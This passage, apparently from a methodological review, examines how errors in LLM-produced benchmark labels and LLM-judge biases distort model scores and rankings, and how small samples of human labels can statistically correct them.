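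This is a sensible way to divide the work, but the published check on the last group leaves out the most important number, which is how often the two people who read the 200 traces rejected a label that both models had agreed on. The two people agreed with each other on more than 95% of the error positions. The builders treat this as a sign that the models' agreed labels are reliable, but two people can also agree that a model's label is wrong.

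### Finding errors from test results

Another filter uses only the record of which models matched which reference labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) adapts a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. On a good question, stronger test-takers are more likely to give the expected answer. If the weaker models match the reference label and the stronger ones don't, the label is suspicious.

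The probability that a model matches the reference label is

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The probability of matching the label is c for a very weak model and d for an extremely strong one. Land and Bikel fitted the curve to each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If d = 0 fits better, stronger models are less likely to match the label, and the method flags the item.

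They applied this to the answers of 114 models on about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. In one flagged item, the answer labeled as better for a question about business etiquette in Japan claimed that women are expected to lead meetings. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% of those with a clear answer had wrong labels.

However, that 95% is based on GPT-5.4's verdicts, which took into account the assessments of several strong models. It therefore measures how well one model-based method predicts another, and both could make the same mistakes. Land and Bikel read the top items themselves and confirmed many of the errors, but found that GPT-5.4 sometimes supported a reference label when the item had no single best answer.

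The method can also flag a correct label if strong models all choose the same plausible wrong answer while weak models guess. Land and Bikel therefore treat a flag as a reason to review an item rather than relabel it. The method also needs results from many models. With GPT-5.4 as the standard, 97% of the top 100 flags were right when the method used 57 models, but only 71% were right when it used seven.

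The main weakness of using other language models to check an LLM annotator's labels is that strong models may make the same mistake as the annotator. They will then agree with the wrong label, and the item won't be flagged. Benchmark builders therefore need to have people check a random sample of the unflagged labels too.

Suppose a filter flags 1,000 of 10,000 labels, and people find that 500 of those are invalid. If they then check 200 unflagged labels and find 6 invalid, there are probably about 270 invalid labels among the 9,000 unflagged labels, and the filter caught about 65% of all invalid labels (95% interval 47% to 80%).

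## How do invalid labels change the scores and rankings of the models tested?

Even careful checking leaves some invalid labels in a benchmark, and these can change the score of every model tested. They change the ranking less often, mainly when some of the models make the same mistakes as the annotator and others don't. The annotator, if it is also tested, is the model most likely to repeat those mistakes.

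### Why a wrong label can raise a score

Take a benchmark with two labels, such as harmful and harmless. Let e be the share of items with a wrong reference label, m the share of items the tested model gets wrong, and w the share on which both are wrong. The model matches the reference label in two situations:

- **Both are right.** This happens on a share 1 − e − m + w of the items. The w is there because subtracting e and m takes away the items on which both are wrong twice.
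- **Both are wrong.** With only two labels, they must have chosen the same wrong one, so the model gets a point for its mistake. This happens on a share w.

Adding the two gives

measured accuracy = 1 − e − m + 2w

The model's true accuracy is 1 − m, so the wrong labels change its score by 2w − e. The score is too low if the model gets most of the mislabelled items right and too high if it gets most of them wrong.

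If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the annotator's, the share of items both get wrong is the product of their error rates. On a task with two possible labels, if 10% of the labels are wrong, a model that is really 95% accurate scores 86%, and one that is really 90% accurate scores 82%. Both scores are too low and the gap has shrunk from 5 points to 4, but the better model still comes first. Unrelated mistakes multiply the gap by 1 − 2e, where e is the label error rate, so they can't reverse the order unless more than half of the labels are wrong. In a small test, though, chance can more easily hide the narrower gap.

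When there are more than two labels, the model and the annotator can give different wrong labels, and the model then gets no point. The formula becomes 1 − e − m + w + s, where s is the share of items on which they give the same wrong label.

### Keep, drop or correct

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, and the LLM annotator mislabelled 100 of them. Model A has no connection with the annotator. It makes 45 mistakes on the 900 items with valid labels and 5 on the other 100, so its true accuracy is 95%. Model B is the annotator, now taking its own test. It repeats all of its labels, including the 100 wrong ones, so its true accuracy is 90%. The builder can do three things with the invalid labels:

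| What the builder does | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the invalid labels | 86% | 100% |
| Drop those 100 items | 95% | 100% |
| Correct the labels | 95% | 90% |

If the builder keeps the labels, A matches 855 valid labels and 5 invalid ones. The formula gives the same result, 1 − 0.10 − 0.05 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.86. For B, every label error is also a model error, so its score is 1 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 2 × 0.10 = 1.

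Dropping the mislabeled items works well for comparing two models unrelated to the annotator. But here, only correcting the labels restores the true order. Dropping the items gives A the right score but leaves B at 100%, because the 100 dropped items are exactly the ones B gets wrong.

Correcting only some of the invalid labels may leave the ranking wrong. If the builder corrects a random share k of the 100 invalid labels, A matches 860 + 90k of the labels and B matches 1,000 − 100k. A overtakes B only after about 74 corrections. If the builder used a filter that found 65% of the invalid labels, B would still wrongly rank first.

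A real LLM annotator wouldn't repeat every label if it labeled the data again, but it would come close, as ChatGPT did in Gilardi's study. Human review doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In Berzak's and Schroeder's experiments, people who saw a model's output while reviewing labels were anchored by it, which raised the model's score on those labels.

The same thing can happen to a model that merely resembles the annotator. Suppose a third model, C, makes 80 mistakes, 60 of them on the mislabelled items. Its true accuracy is 92%, but it scores 94% against the uncorrected labels, compared with A's 86%. C would still beat A if it shared only 21 of its 80 mistakes with the annotator.

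### Deliberately corrupting the labels

*BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025) measured how much wrong labels change a real ranking. The benchmark asks models how a Python program's running time or memory use changes with the size of its input. For example, it might stay constant, grow in proportion to the input size, or grow with its square. An ordinary program, rather than a language model, produces the labels by running each piece of code on larger and larger inputs and finding the curve that best fits the measurements. In samples of 125, its labels matched human ones 84% of the time for running time and 82% for memory.

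To test whether a lead of two or three points is meaningful when so many labels are doubtful, the researchers set out to change another 15% of the labels and recalculated the scores. They did this in three ways: choosing a new label at random, moving the label one step towards less efficient code (slower, or using more memory), and moving it one step towards more efficient code. Between 11% and 15% of the labels actually changed, because some had no neighbour in the chosen direction.

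| Labels | Change | Relative change in scores | Pairs of models that swapped places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | Random label | −14.3% to −13.7% | 0 of 45 |
| Running time | One step slower | −13.3% to −12.3% | 0 of 45 |
| Running time | One step faster | −13.5% to −11.4% | 2 of 45 |
| Memory | Random label | −11.2% to −8.9% | 0 of 66 |
| Memory | One step up | −12.9% to −11.4% | 3 of 66 |
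| Memory | One step down | −6.7% to +5.0% | 9 of 66 |

In most rows, every model lost nearly the same proportion of its score, so the ranking hardly changed. All the models are scored against the same wrong labels, so most of the effect cancels when you compare two of them. Chambon and colleagues also simulated giving each model its own set of wrong labels. With random changes to the running-time labels, this made the uncertainty in the difference between two models 2.6 times as large. Comparing a 16% error rate directly with a three-point lead wrongly assumes that the label errors differ from model to model.

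The formula explains why the last row is the exception. Llama 4 Scout tends to underestimate memory use. About 60% of its wrong answers were one step below the reference label, compared with 41% for Qwen3 32B. When the researchers moved the labels down a step, many of Scout's wrong answers counted as correct, and its score rose by 5% while Qwen's fell by 6.7%. Several of the other models had started with nearly equal scores, so even modest differences of this kind changed their order.

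This is good evidence that rankings can withstand a lot of label error when the annotator has no connection with the models. It is weaker evidence that the published ranking is correct, because about a sixth of the labels disagreed with human ones before the experiment started, so the swaps changed an already imperfect ranking. The Scout result also shows that identical labels can have very different effects on models with different tendencies. This weakens the researchers' argument that a systematic error in their program affects every model identically because all the models share the same labels.

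Corrections to older benchmarks have also changed scores while leaving rankings mostly intact. Chambon and colleagues cite HumanEval, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. Better tests cut the reported scores by as much as 29%, but only models that were nearly tied changed places. The ranking in Tang and Qu's study was similarly stable.

In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller corrected the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that the ranking of image classifiers on the full test set did not change. But when they raised the share of previously mislabelled images by 6 percentage points, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50. They attributed this to larger models having learned more of the labelling mistakes in their training data, which contained the same kinds of error as the test set. Similarly, a model trained on labels from the annotator that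 also labelled the test can share that annotator's mistakes, even if the two have completely different designs.

### Swapping the annotator

Another way to test a ranking is to have a different model supply the labels. *Standardizing Longitudinal Chest X-ray Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (Wang, Figueredo and colleagues, 2026) tried this with seven systems that write radiology reports. The systems are scored on whether their reports describe the same change in a patient's disease as the radiologist's report. Qwen2.5-32B labels each condition in both reports as improved, worsened or unchanged. Its F1 for these labels was 83% on reports that physicians had annotated.

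The ranking of the seven systems stayed highly consistent when Gemini 3 Flash labelled the radiologists' reports instead of Qwen. The ranking from Qwen's labels also correlated strongly with one from human labels on 100 randomly chosen samples. This was a favourable case, because neither annotator was among the systems tested and the systems were far apart, with F1 scores between 43% and 57%. However, the top two, Libra and Maira2, were less than a point apart, and their difference wasn't statistically significant with Qwen's labels.

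The swap was only partial because Qwen still labelled the generated reports. The two models may also share some mistakes. The comparison with human labels is therefore better evidence, even though the sample was small.

Wang and colleagues point out that Qwen tends to label a condition as unchanged when a sentence is ambiguous, so a system that keeps writing "all findings remain unchanged" may get a better score for that label than it deserves. R2Gen, which is not given the patient's earlier scans or reports, had an F1 of 54.5% for unchanged conditions but 0% for improved ones. Reporting a separate score for each label makes such systems easier to identify.

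### The annotator as a ceiling

The most developed debate about circularity comes from research on search engines. A search benchmark has a collection of documents, a set of queries, and labels marking which documents are relevant to each query. A system scores well if it ranks the relevant documents near the top. People have traditionally supplied these labels, notably for the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run every year since 1991. Labelling for a typical TREC task takes about six people two to four weeks, so researchers are strongly tempted to use a language model instead.

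Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, argues that the annotator sets a ceiling on the scores. A system gets the highest possible score by ranking every document labelled relevant ahead of the others. If a better system finds a relevant document that the annotator labelled irrelevant, its score goes down. The benchmark therefore can't distinguish a system that improves on the annotator from one that makes mistakes.

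In the 1,000-item example, a model that made no mistakes would score 90%, while B, the annotator, would score 100% despite being wrong on a tenth of the items. This is a particular problem for benchmarks that stay in use after newer models have replaced their annotators. A newer model will lose points on each item that it gets right and the annotator got wrong, and its developers might conclude that they had made it worse.

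Soboroff also argues that labelling documents and searching for them are the same task, since both involve predicting which documents are relevant. If a language model were the best judge of relevance, developers would build it into their search systems, and the benchmark would then compare the model with itself. He had seen something similar in 2001, when he replaced the human labels with random choices from the documents that the competing systems had found, which made the best systems look like the worst. A later analysis explained that the random choices favoured documents many systems had found, so the scores measured how closely a system resembled the others. The best systems scored poorly because they had found documents the others missed.

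Soboroff accepts that human labels set a ceiling too, and that human annotators make mistakes and disagree with each other. But he argues that search engines exist to serve people, so human judgement is the right target. This is convincing for search, where relevance depends on what a person needs, but less so for a benchmark whose labels state facts, because a model can be right where the human annotator is wrong.

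The ceiling also has little effect on the scores of systems far below it, unless they share the annotator's mistakes. Soboroff allows an exception for an annotator that has information the tested systems lack. If the annotator is trained on human labels for the same queries, its own labels can still be useful for measuring systems that had no access to those human labels.

### Can automatic labels replace human ones?

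In an analysis of TREC's 2024 results, Upadhyay and colleagues compared human relevance labels with labels from UMBRELA, a tool that uses a language model to rate how relevant a passage is to a query. The two sets of labels ranked 75 systems in almost the same order. The researchers concluded that the automatic labels "can replace fully manual judgments to accurately capture run-level effectiveness". A "run" is one system's results on the whole test, so the claim is about average scores, and individual labels may still be wrong. They also found no clear benefit from having people refine UMBRELA's labels, or from having UMBRELA filter the passages before people judged them.

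Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reply that the overall agreement hides the comparisons that matter most. Both sides measure agreement with Kendall's tau (τ), which compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = 1 − 2d

Here d is the share of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders, ignoring ties. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Across all 75 systems tau was 0.89, so the rankings from human and automatic labels disagreed on only 5% or 6% of pairs. But many of the 75 systems' pairs match a good system with a very poor one, which almost any labels would rank correctly. Among the 20 best systems tau was only 0.51, so about a quarter of the pairs were in opposite orders. The system that came first with automatic labels was fifth with human ones.

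Researchers usually want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones, and a tau of 0.51 is too low to judge that reliably. But the model's labels aren't the only reason for the drop. The best systems have similar scores, and people had labelled only 27 queries, so the human ranking is itself uncertain, as Clarke and Dietz acknowledge. A second group of human annotators would have shown how much disagreement to expect. Soboroff recalls that Ellen Voorhees found in 1998 that differences between human judges didn't change the relative order of systems at TREC, but that may not hold for these 20 systems and 27 queries.

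### What happens when every system uses the annotator

Clarke's team designed one of the systems in the 2024 test to exploit automatic labels. They collected the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o judge which were most relevant, and ranked the documents mainly by its preferences. The system came fifth with the automatic labels and 28th with the human ones. The team used a model and prompt similar to UMBRELA's and didn't need UMBRELA's own labels.

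Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if everyone used the annotator as part of their search system, which developers might do with no intention of cheating. They took each system's results, reordered them by UMBRELA's labels, and scored the new rankings with both sets of labels. These are the values of tau between the human and automatic rankings:

| Systems compared | Original results | Results reordered by the annotator |
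|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | about 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

A tau of −0.40 among five systems means that the two sets of labels disagreed on which system was better in 7 of the 10 pairs. Twelve systems scored between 0.68 and 0.72 out of 1 with the human labels, but above 0.95 with the automatic labels. The automatic scores would suggest that search is almost solved.

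The inflated scores are the strongest part of this evidence. The negative tau is much weaker, because it is based on just 10 pairs and the reordering had made the systems so alike that even good human labels might not rank them reliably. The simulation is also an extreme case, because every system used the exact labels that would later score it, so each resembles model B in the earlier example.

Reordering search results by UMBRELA's labels consistently improved the systems' scores under the human labels too, so UMBRELA's labels contain a lot of useful information about relevance. A benchmark builder could reasonably use them to separate good search systems from bad ones. But once developers add the annotator to their systems, its labels can no longer measure how much the systems have improved.

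### Does the annotator favour systems built on language models?

A search system doesn't have to contain the annotator to benefit from it. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested whether labels from Gemini models favour any ranking made by a language model. They used 97 queries from TREC's 2019 and 2020 tests, and every system had to reorder the same 100 passages for each query. One of the rankings was artificial. It placed the passages in the order of their human relevance labels, so it was as good as possible by that standard. These are the scores on the 2019 queries, where 1 is the maximum:

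| Ranking method | Scored with human labels | Scored with Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching (BM25) | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| RankT5, a fine-tuned language model | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Order of the human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 |

The artificial ranking scored well above both language models with human labels, but below both with Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels. Balog and colleagues describe this as a clear and substantial bias towards rankers based on language models.

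The artificial ranking's score of 0.892 is also circular, because the ranking came from the same human labels used to score it. The experiment shows that each set of labels favours rankings made from a similar source. The keyword system is a fairer comparison, because neither people nor a language model produced its ranking. Gemini 1.5 Flash beat it by 0.241 with the human labels and by 0.235 with the automatic ones. This gives no sign that the automatic labels favour Gemini, although scores close to 1 have little room to rise, which could hide such an effect.

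There is weak evidence that Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels are biased toward other Gemini models. On the 2020 queries, another language model, FLAN-UL2, scored slightly higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash with the human labels (0.718 against 0.699), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored higher (0.933 against 0.917) and the difference was significant, so a researcher who had only those labels would have reported a real improvement.

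Balog and colleagues found no such bias towards text written by a language model. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages from 4,000 query-passage pairs, then had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate the relevance of both versions. If anything, the rewritten passages got slightly lower ratings. Agreement between models about which passages are relevant therefore seems to matter more than a familiar writing style, at least for this pair of models.

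### Labels that are too generous

Many language models also label too many passages as relevant. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, using the same TREC tests and four small open models with three to eight billion parameters. When the models chose between relevant and not relevant, they rated 19% to 45% of the passages too high and 2% to 11% too low. The models' confidence was about as high for false positives as for correct labels, so a builder couldn't use it to find the mistakes.

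If an annotator overrates every system's passages equally, all the scores rise and the ranking stays the same. The ranking changes only if some systems return more of the overrated passages than others. This seems likely, because the annotating models gave passages lower ratings when Yu and colleagues shortened them without changing their meaning. A search system that returns short, precise passages could therefore rank below one that returns long ones, even if people found both equally useful.

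Asking the models to compare two passages worked better in one respect. When a model gave the same answer after the researchers swapped the order of the passages, it was right in 85% to 93% of cases. But the models contradicted themselves on 24% to 45% of the pairs. A benchmark builder could keep the consistent answers and have people judge the contradictory pairs.

Newer models don't necessarily label this generously. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) found that some language models labelled too many Wikipedia articles as relevant, but larger and newer ones labelled too few. The models had particular trouble when only a small passage in a long article was relevant. Scores on a generously labelled benchmark aren't comparable with scores on a strictly labelled one. The same problem can arise between versions of one benchmark if its builder changes the annotator.

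### Measuring self-bias and family-bias

LLM judges can introduce a more direct form of favouritism, because they see the tested models' answers. Self-bias is a judge's tendency to score its own answers higher than equally good answers from other models. Family-bias is the same tendency towards answers from models in the same developer's series. A judge may give itself the top score because its answers are the best, and it may score itself higher than people do because it scores every model generously, so neither result alone shows self-bias.

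Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate these explanations with a regression. Leaving out a term for the aspect of quality being rated, the model is

judge's score = a + b × human score + γ (if the answer is its own) + λ (if it comes from the same family)

The constant a is the amount the judge adds to every score, and b is how closely its scores follow the human ones. Self-bias is γ, and family-bias is λ. Suppose b is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and a is zero. If two answers both have a human score of 0.5, the judge gives 0.4 to an answer from another developer's model and 0.65 to its own.

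The researchers had nine models answer 596 prompts. Three trained people scored each answer for qualities such as completeness and helpfulness, and the nine models scored all the answers as well. The self-bias varied a lot between models:

- GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high.
- Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-bias.
- Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low.

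GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured other models from their own families.

These estimates depend heavily on the human scores. The three raters' average Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.28, although all three gave the same score 81% of the time. If the human scores miss some real differences in quality, the regression will count those differences as bias. A strong model would then seem to favour its own answers, and a weak one would seem to underrate them. The results roughly fit this pattern for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B but not for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so poor human scores probably don't explain everything. All nine models are now old, and the differences between them are a good reason to measure self-bias in each new judge instead of assuming it.

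The judges' average scores for different models mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0, so a bias of a few hundredths could move a model several places in the ranking. The simplest precaution is to leave the judge and any related models out of the comparison, or to have an unrelated model score them.

An LLM annotator that labels items before the test can't favour any model's answers in this way, because it has no access to them. Models related to the annotator gain only by making the same mistakes it does, as model C did.

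### Which comparisons survive

The two-label formula gives a way to decide whether a particular lead is safe. Let r be the share of the mislabelled items on which a model repeats the invalid label, so that w = e × r. The measured gap between models A and B is then

measured gap = true gap + 2e × (r_A − r_B)

In the 1,000-item example, A repeats 5% of the invalid labels and B repeats all of them. This changes A's measured lead over B by 2 × 0.10 × (0.05 − 1), or −19 points, so A scores 14 points below B when its true accuracy is 5 points higher.

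A builder who has found some invalid labels in a manual check can estimate r for each model by counting how many of those labels the model repeats. If 5% of all labels are invalid, and one model repeats 60% of those in the sample while another repeats 30%, the first model's score has an unfair advantage of about 3 points. The first model is probably worse if it leads by only 2 points, but almost certainly better if it leads by 10, provided the sample of invalid labels is large enough to make the estimate reliable.

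Large score differences between models that have no connection with the annotator should therefore persist despite a fair amount of label error, as in *BigO(Bench)* and the radiology study. Small differences may not persist, particularly near the top of a ranking, where researchers most often want to claim an improvement. As the Scout result showed, label error can distort small differences even without circularity, because two unrelated models may still tend to answer differently.

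Unless the builder has corrected most of the invalid labels, comparisons that involve the annotator, closely related models, or models trained on its labels are unreliable. So are score gains that a developer reports after adding the annotator to a system. Part of such a gain may be real, as it was for the reordered search results, but the annotator's own labels can't be used to measure how much.

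Absolute scores are the results least to be trusted when labels are invalid. A model that scores 86% could really be 95% accurate, and one that scores 100% could be only 90% accurate. To estimate true accuracy without correcting the whole benchmark, its builder needs human labels for at least a random sample of the items.

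## Can a small set of human labels correct the scores?

A random sample of human labels can remove the bias from a benchmark's average scores without anyone relabelling the whole benchmark. But the corrected score is an estimate, and it can be less precise than a score based on the human labels alone. The correction method depends on whether the language model graded answers or supplied the reference labels.

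### Correcting an LLM judge's score

Suppose an LLM judge marks each answer as correct or incorrect. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of truly correct answers that it accepts, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of truly incorrect answers that it rejects. If the tested model's true accuracy is θ, the judge accepts a share p of its answers:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving this for θ gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It is the same calculation as the one for reviewers tested with planted errors:

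θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 accepts 70% of the answers, the corrected accuracy is 0.40 / 0.65, or about 61.5%. The raw score was too high because this judge accepts 30% of wrong answers. For a very good model, the raw score would be too low, because the judge also rejects 5% of correct answers, so a model that made no mistakes would score only 95%.

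Nobody knows a judge's exact sensitivity and specificity, so people have to grade some answers to estimate them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for this extra uncertainty. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the 95% margin is

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

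Here n is the number of answers that only the judge graded. People graded a separate set and found m₁ answers correct and m₀ incorrect. In the example, if the judge grades 1,000 answers and people grade 200 others drawn at random, the margin is about ±8 points. An interval that ignored the judge's mistakes would run from about 67% to 73% and would not contain the true accuracy. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, such intervals almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected ones did about 95% of the time.

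Another test of the correction used Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and its error rates were estimated from a random 10% of the human votes. The correction removed most of the bias in the win rates of six models, but the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to distinguish models of similar quality.

If people are grading answers anyway, the builder could report their results alone. In the example, 200 human grades would give a margin of about ±7 points, slightly better than the corrected score's. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction does better than the same number of human grades alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 85%, no matter how many answers the judge grades. At 90%, the correction does better only for models whose true accuracy is between about 17% and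 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

### Correcting scores based on a model's labels

When an LLM annotator has supplied the reference labels, the builder can correct each tested model's score as follows:

1. Score the model on every item against the annotator's labels.
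2. Draw a random sample of items and have people label them.
3. Score the model on this sample twice, once against the human labels and once against the annotator's.
4. Subtract the annotator-based sample score from the human-based one, and add the result to the full score.

This correction is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, a method for combining a model's predictions with a small number of trusted measurements. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). It makes no assumption about the kind of mistakes the model makes. Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation for averages.

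In a very large benchmark with the same error rates as the 1,000-item example, model A scores 86% but is really 95% accurate, while model B, the annotator, scores 100% but is really 90% accurate. On a random sample, A's score is on average 9 points higher with the human labels than with the annotator's, and B's is 10 points lower. The corrected scores are therefore 86 + 9 = 95% and 100 − 10 = 90% on average, which restores the true order. The correction doesn't identify which of the unsampled labels are wrong, so those errors stay in the dataset.

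Design-based supervised learning, introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), uses the same idea but allows some items to be sampled with a higher probability than others. It divides each sampled item's difference by that probability. If people label 20% of the items with a rare label and 1% of the rest, a difference counts 5 times in the rare group and 100 times in the other. On 18 social science tasks, this method had little bias, and its intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) compared it with prediction-powered inference at realistic sample sizes and found a trade-off between bias and variance, so neither method is clearly better for every dataset.

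### When the model's labels add noise

The corrected scores of A and B are right on average, but any one sample can be well off. For an average score, the 95% margin of prediction-powered inference is

±1.96 × √(σ_d²/n + σ_f²/N)

The number of human-labelled items is n, and σ_d² is the variance across items of the difference between the human-based and annotator-based scores. N is the number of items with only the annotator's label, and σ_f² is the variance of the annotator-based score. In a very large benchmark, the second term is close to zero, so the correction improves on human labels alone only if the differences vary less than the human-based scores.

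The corrected gap between A and B varies more from sample to sample. On 95 of every 1,000 items, A is right and the annotator is wrong. The human label puts A one point ahead of B on such an item, but the annotator's label puts B one point ahead, a difference of two points. A sample of 200 contains about 19 of these items, and each one raises the corrected gap by 2/200, or one percentage point. The gap before correction is −14 points, so a sample with 19 such items gives the correct gap of +5. A sample with 14 gives a gap of zero, and one with 24 gives A a lead of 10 points.

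These are the 95% margins with 200 human labels, in percentage points:

| Estimate | Human labels alone | Ordinary correction | Correction with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's accuracy | ±3.0 | ±4.2 | ±2.6 |
| B's accuracy | ±4.2 | ±4.2 | ±4.2 |
| A's lead over B | ±5.1 | ±8.1 | ±4.8 |

The last column uses a method from Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, who add a weight, λ, to limit the harm that poor labels can do:

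corrected score = human-based score on the sample + λ × (annotator-based score on the other items − annotator-based score on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the ordinary correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the annotator. The method estimates the best weight from the data, so with large enough samples it should almost never do worse than human labels alone. The best weight is about 0.32 for A's accuracy. For the gap it is about −0.36, because when the annotator's labels favour B on an item, A is usually the one that is right. If a builder allowed only weights from 0 to 1, the weight for the gap would be 0, which leaves only the human labels. Weighting can't help with B's accuracy, because B matches all of the annotator's labels and so scores 100% against them on any sample.

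The correction is much more useful when the annotator makes few mistakes and the tested model makes many. Suppose only 2% of the annotator's labels are wrong and the tested model is 70% accurate. With 200 human labels, the corrected score has a margin of about ±2 points, against ±6 for the human labels alone. Matching that precision without the annotator would take about 2,000 human labels.

This kind of correction also works for an LLM judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in large samples, this correction is more precise than correcting for sensitivity and specificity. In the earlier example, it would reduce the margin from about ±8 points to ±6, or to ±5 with the best weight.

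Builders can calculate in advance how many human labels they need. For an 80% chance of detecting A's five-point lead, they would need about 430 human-labeled items if they used human labels alone, and about 1,080 if they used the ordinary correction. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives general formulas and warns that researchers who treat the model's labels as human ones when planning will choose too small a sample. Picking the best of several models can take even more labels. In an experiment with eight models in *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the best correction identified the top model only about 65% of the time with 400 human labels, even though its overall ranking closely matched the true one (a rank correlation of 0.94).

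### Why one set of human grades may not serve every model

If the benchmark has fixed reference labels, people label the sample only once. The builder can compare those labels with any model's answers, although each model needs its own correction. If an LLM judge grades the answers instead, people have to grade a new sample for each model, because each model produces different answers. A builder may be tempted to avoid this by estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reusing them for every model.

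Lee and colleagues show that human labels of one model's answers can be used to correct another model's score, even if the two models differ greatly in accuracy, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Labels can't be reused this way with prediction-powered inference. In the judge example, if people had graded answers from another model that was only 50% accurate, the judge would have accepted 62.5% of those answers, so the correction would be −12.5 points. Applying it to the raw score of 70% gives 57.5% instead of the correct 61.5%.

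But a judge's error rates may well differ between models, because some models make more convincing mistakes than others. Suppose a second model is also 61.5% accurate, but the judge accepts half of its wrong answers. Its raw score is 77.7%, and the shared correction changes this to 73.4%, so it appears to lead by about 12 points even though the two models are equally accurate. The correction increases the error from 7.7 points in the raw scores because it divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, called Youden's J, which is 0.65 here. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

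Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found much worse errors in real data. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many academic subjects. In biology, Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates were:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
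| Sensitivity and specificity shared by both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Sensitivity and specificity for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction placed the better model far behind, with high confidence. The judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Weighted prediction-powered inference put the correct model ahead, but its interval excluded the true lead.

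Checking J for each model would have revealed the problem in biology beforehand. The check was less helpful in mathematics, where J was higher and the difference between the models could have been due to chance. Gemma's true lead there was 0.3 points, but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Weighted prediction-powered inference put it 0.9 points behind, with an interval that included the true lead. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with its uncertainty, and weakening the claims if J is low or differs between models. His results strongly support grading some of each model's answers by hand.

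### Can repeated judgements replace human labels?

Asking the same judge several times is cheaper than asking people, and statistical methods called latent-class models attempt to estimate the judge's error rates from the pattern of its answers. They treat the correct label as unknown and need no human labels. The standard version assumes that a judge's repeated answers are independent once the correct label is fixed.

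Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested this assumption with 52,500 judgements. Seven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters decided whether answers agreed with a reference answer, ten times per item, under three different prompts. The number of independent judgements that N repeats are worth is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

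where ρ is the correlation between two judgements of the same item. If ρ is 0.8, ten repeats are worth only about 1.2 independent judgements, and no number of repeats is worth more than 1.25. On the test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten repeats were worth between 1.07 and 1.81.

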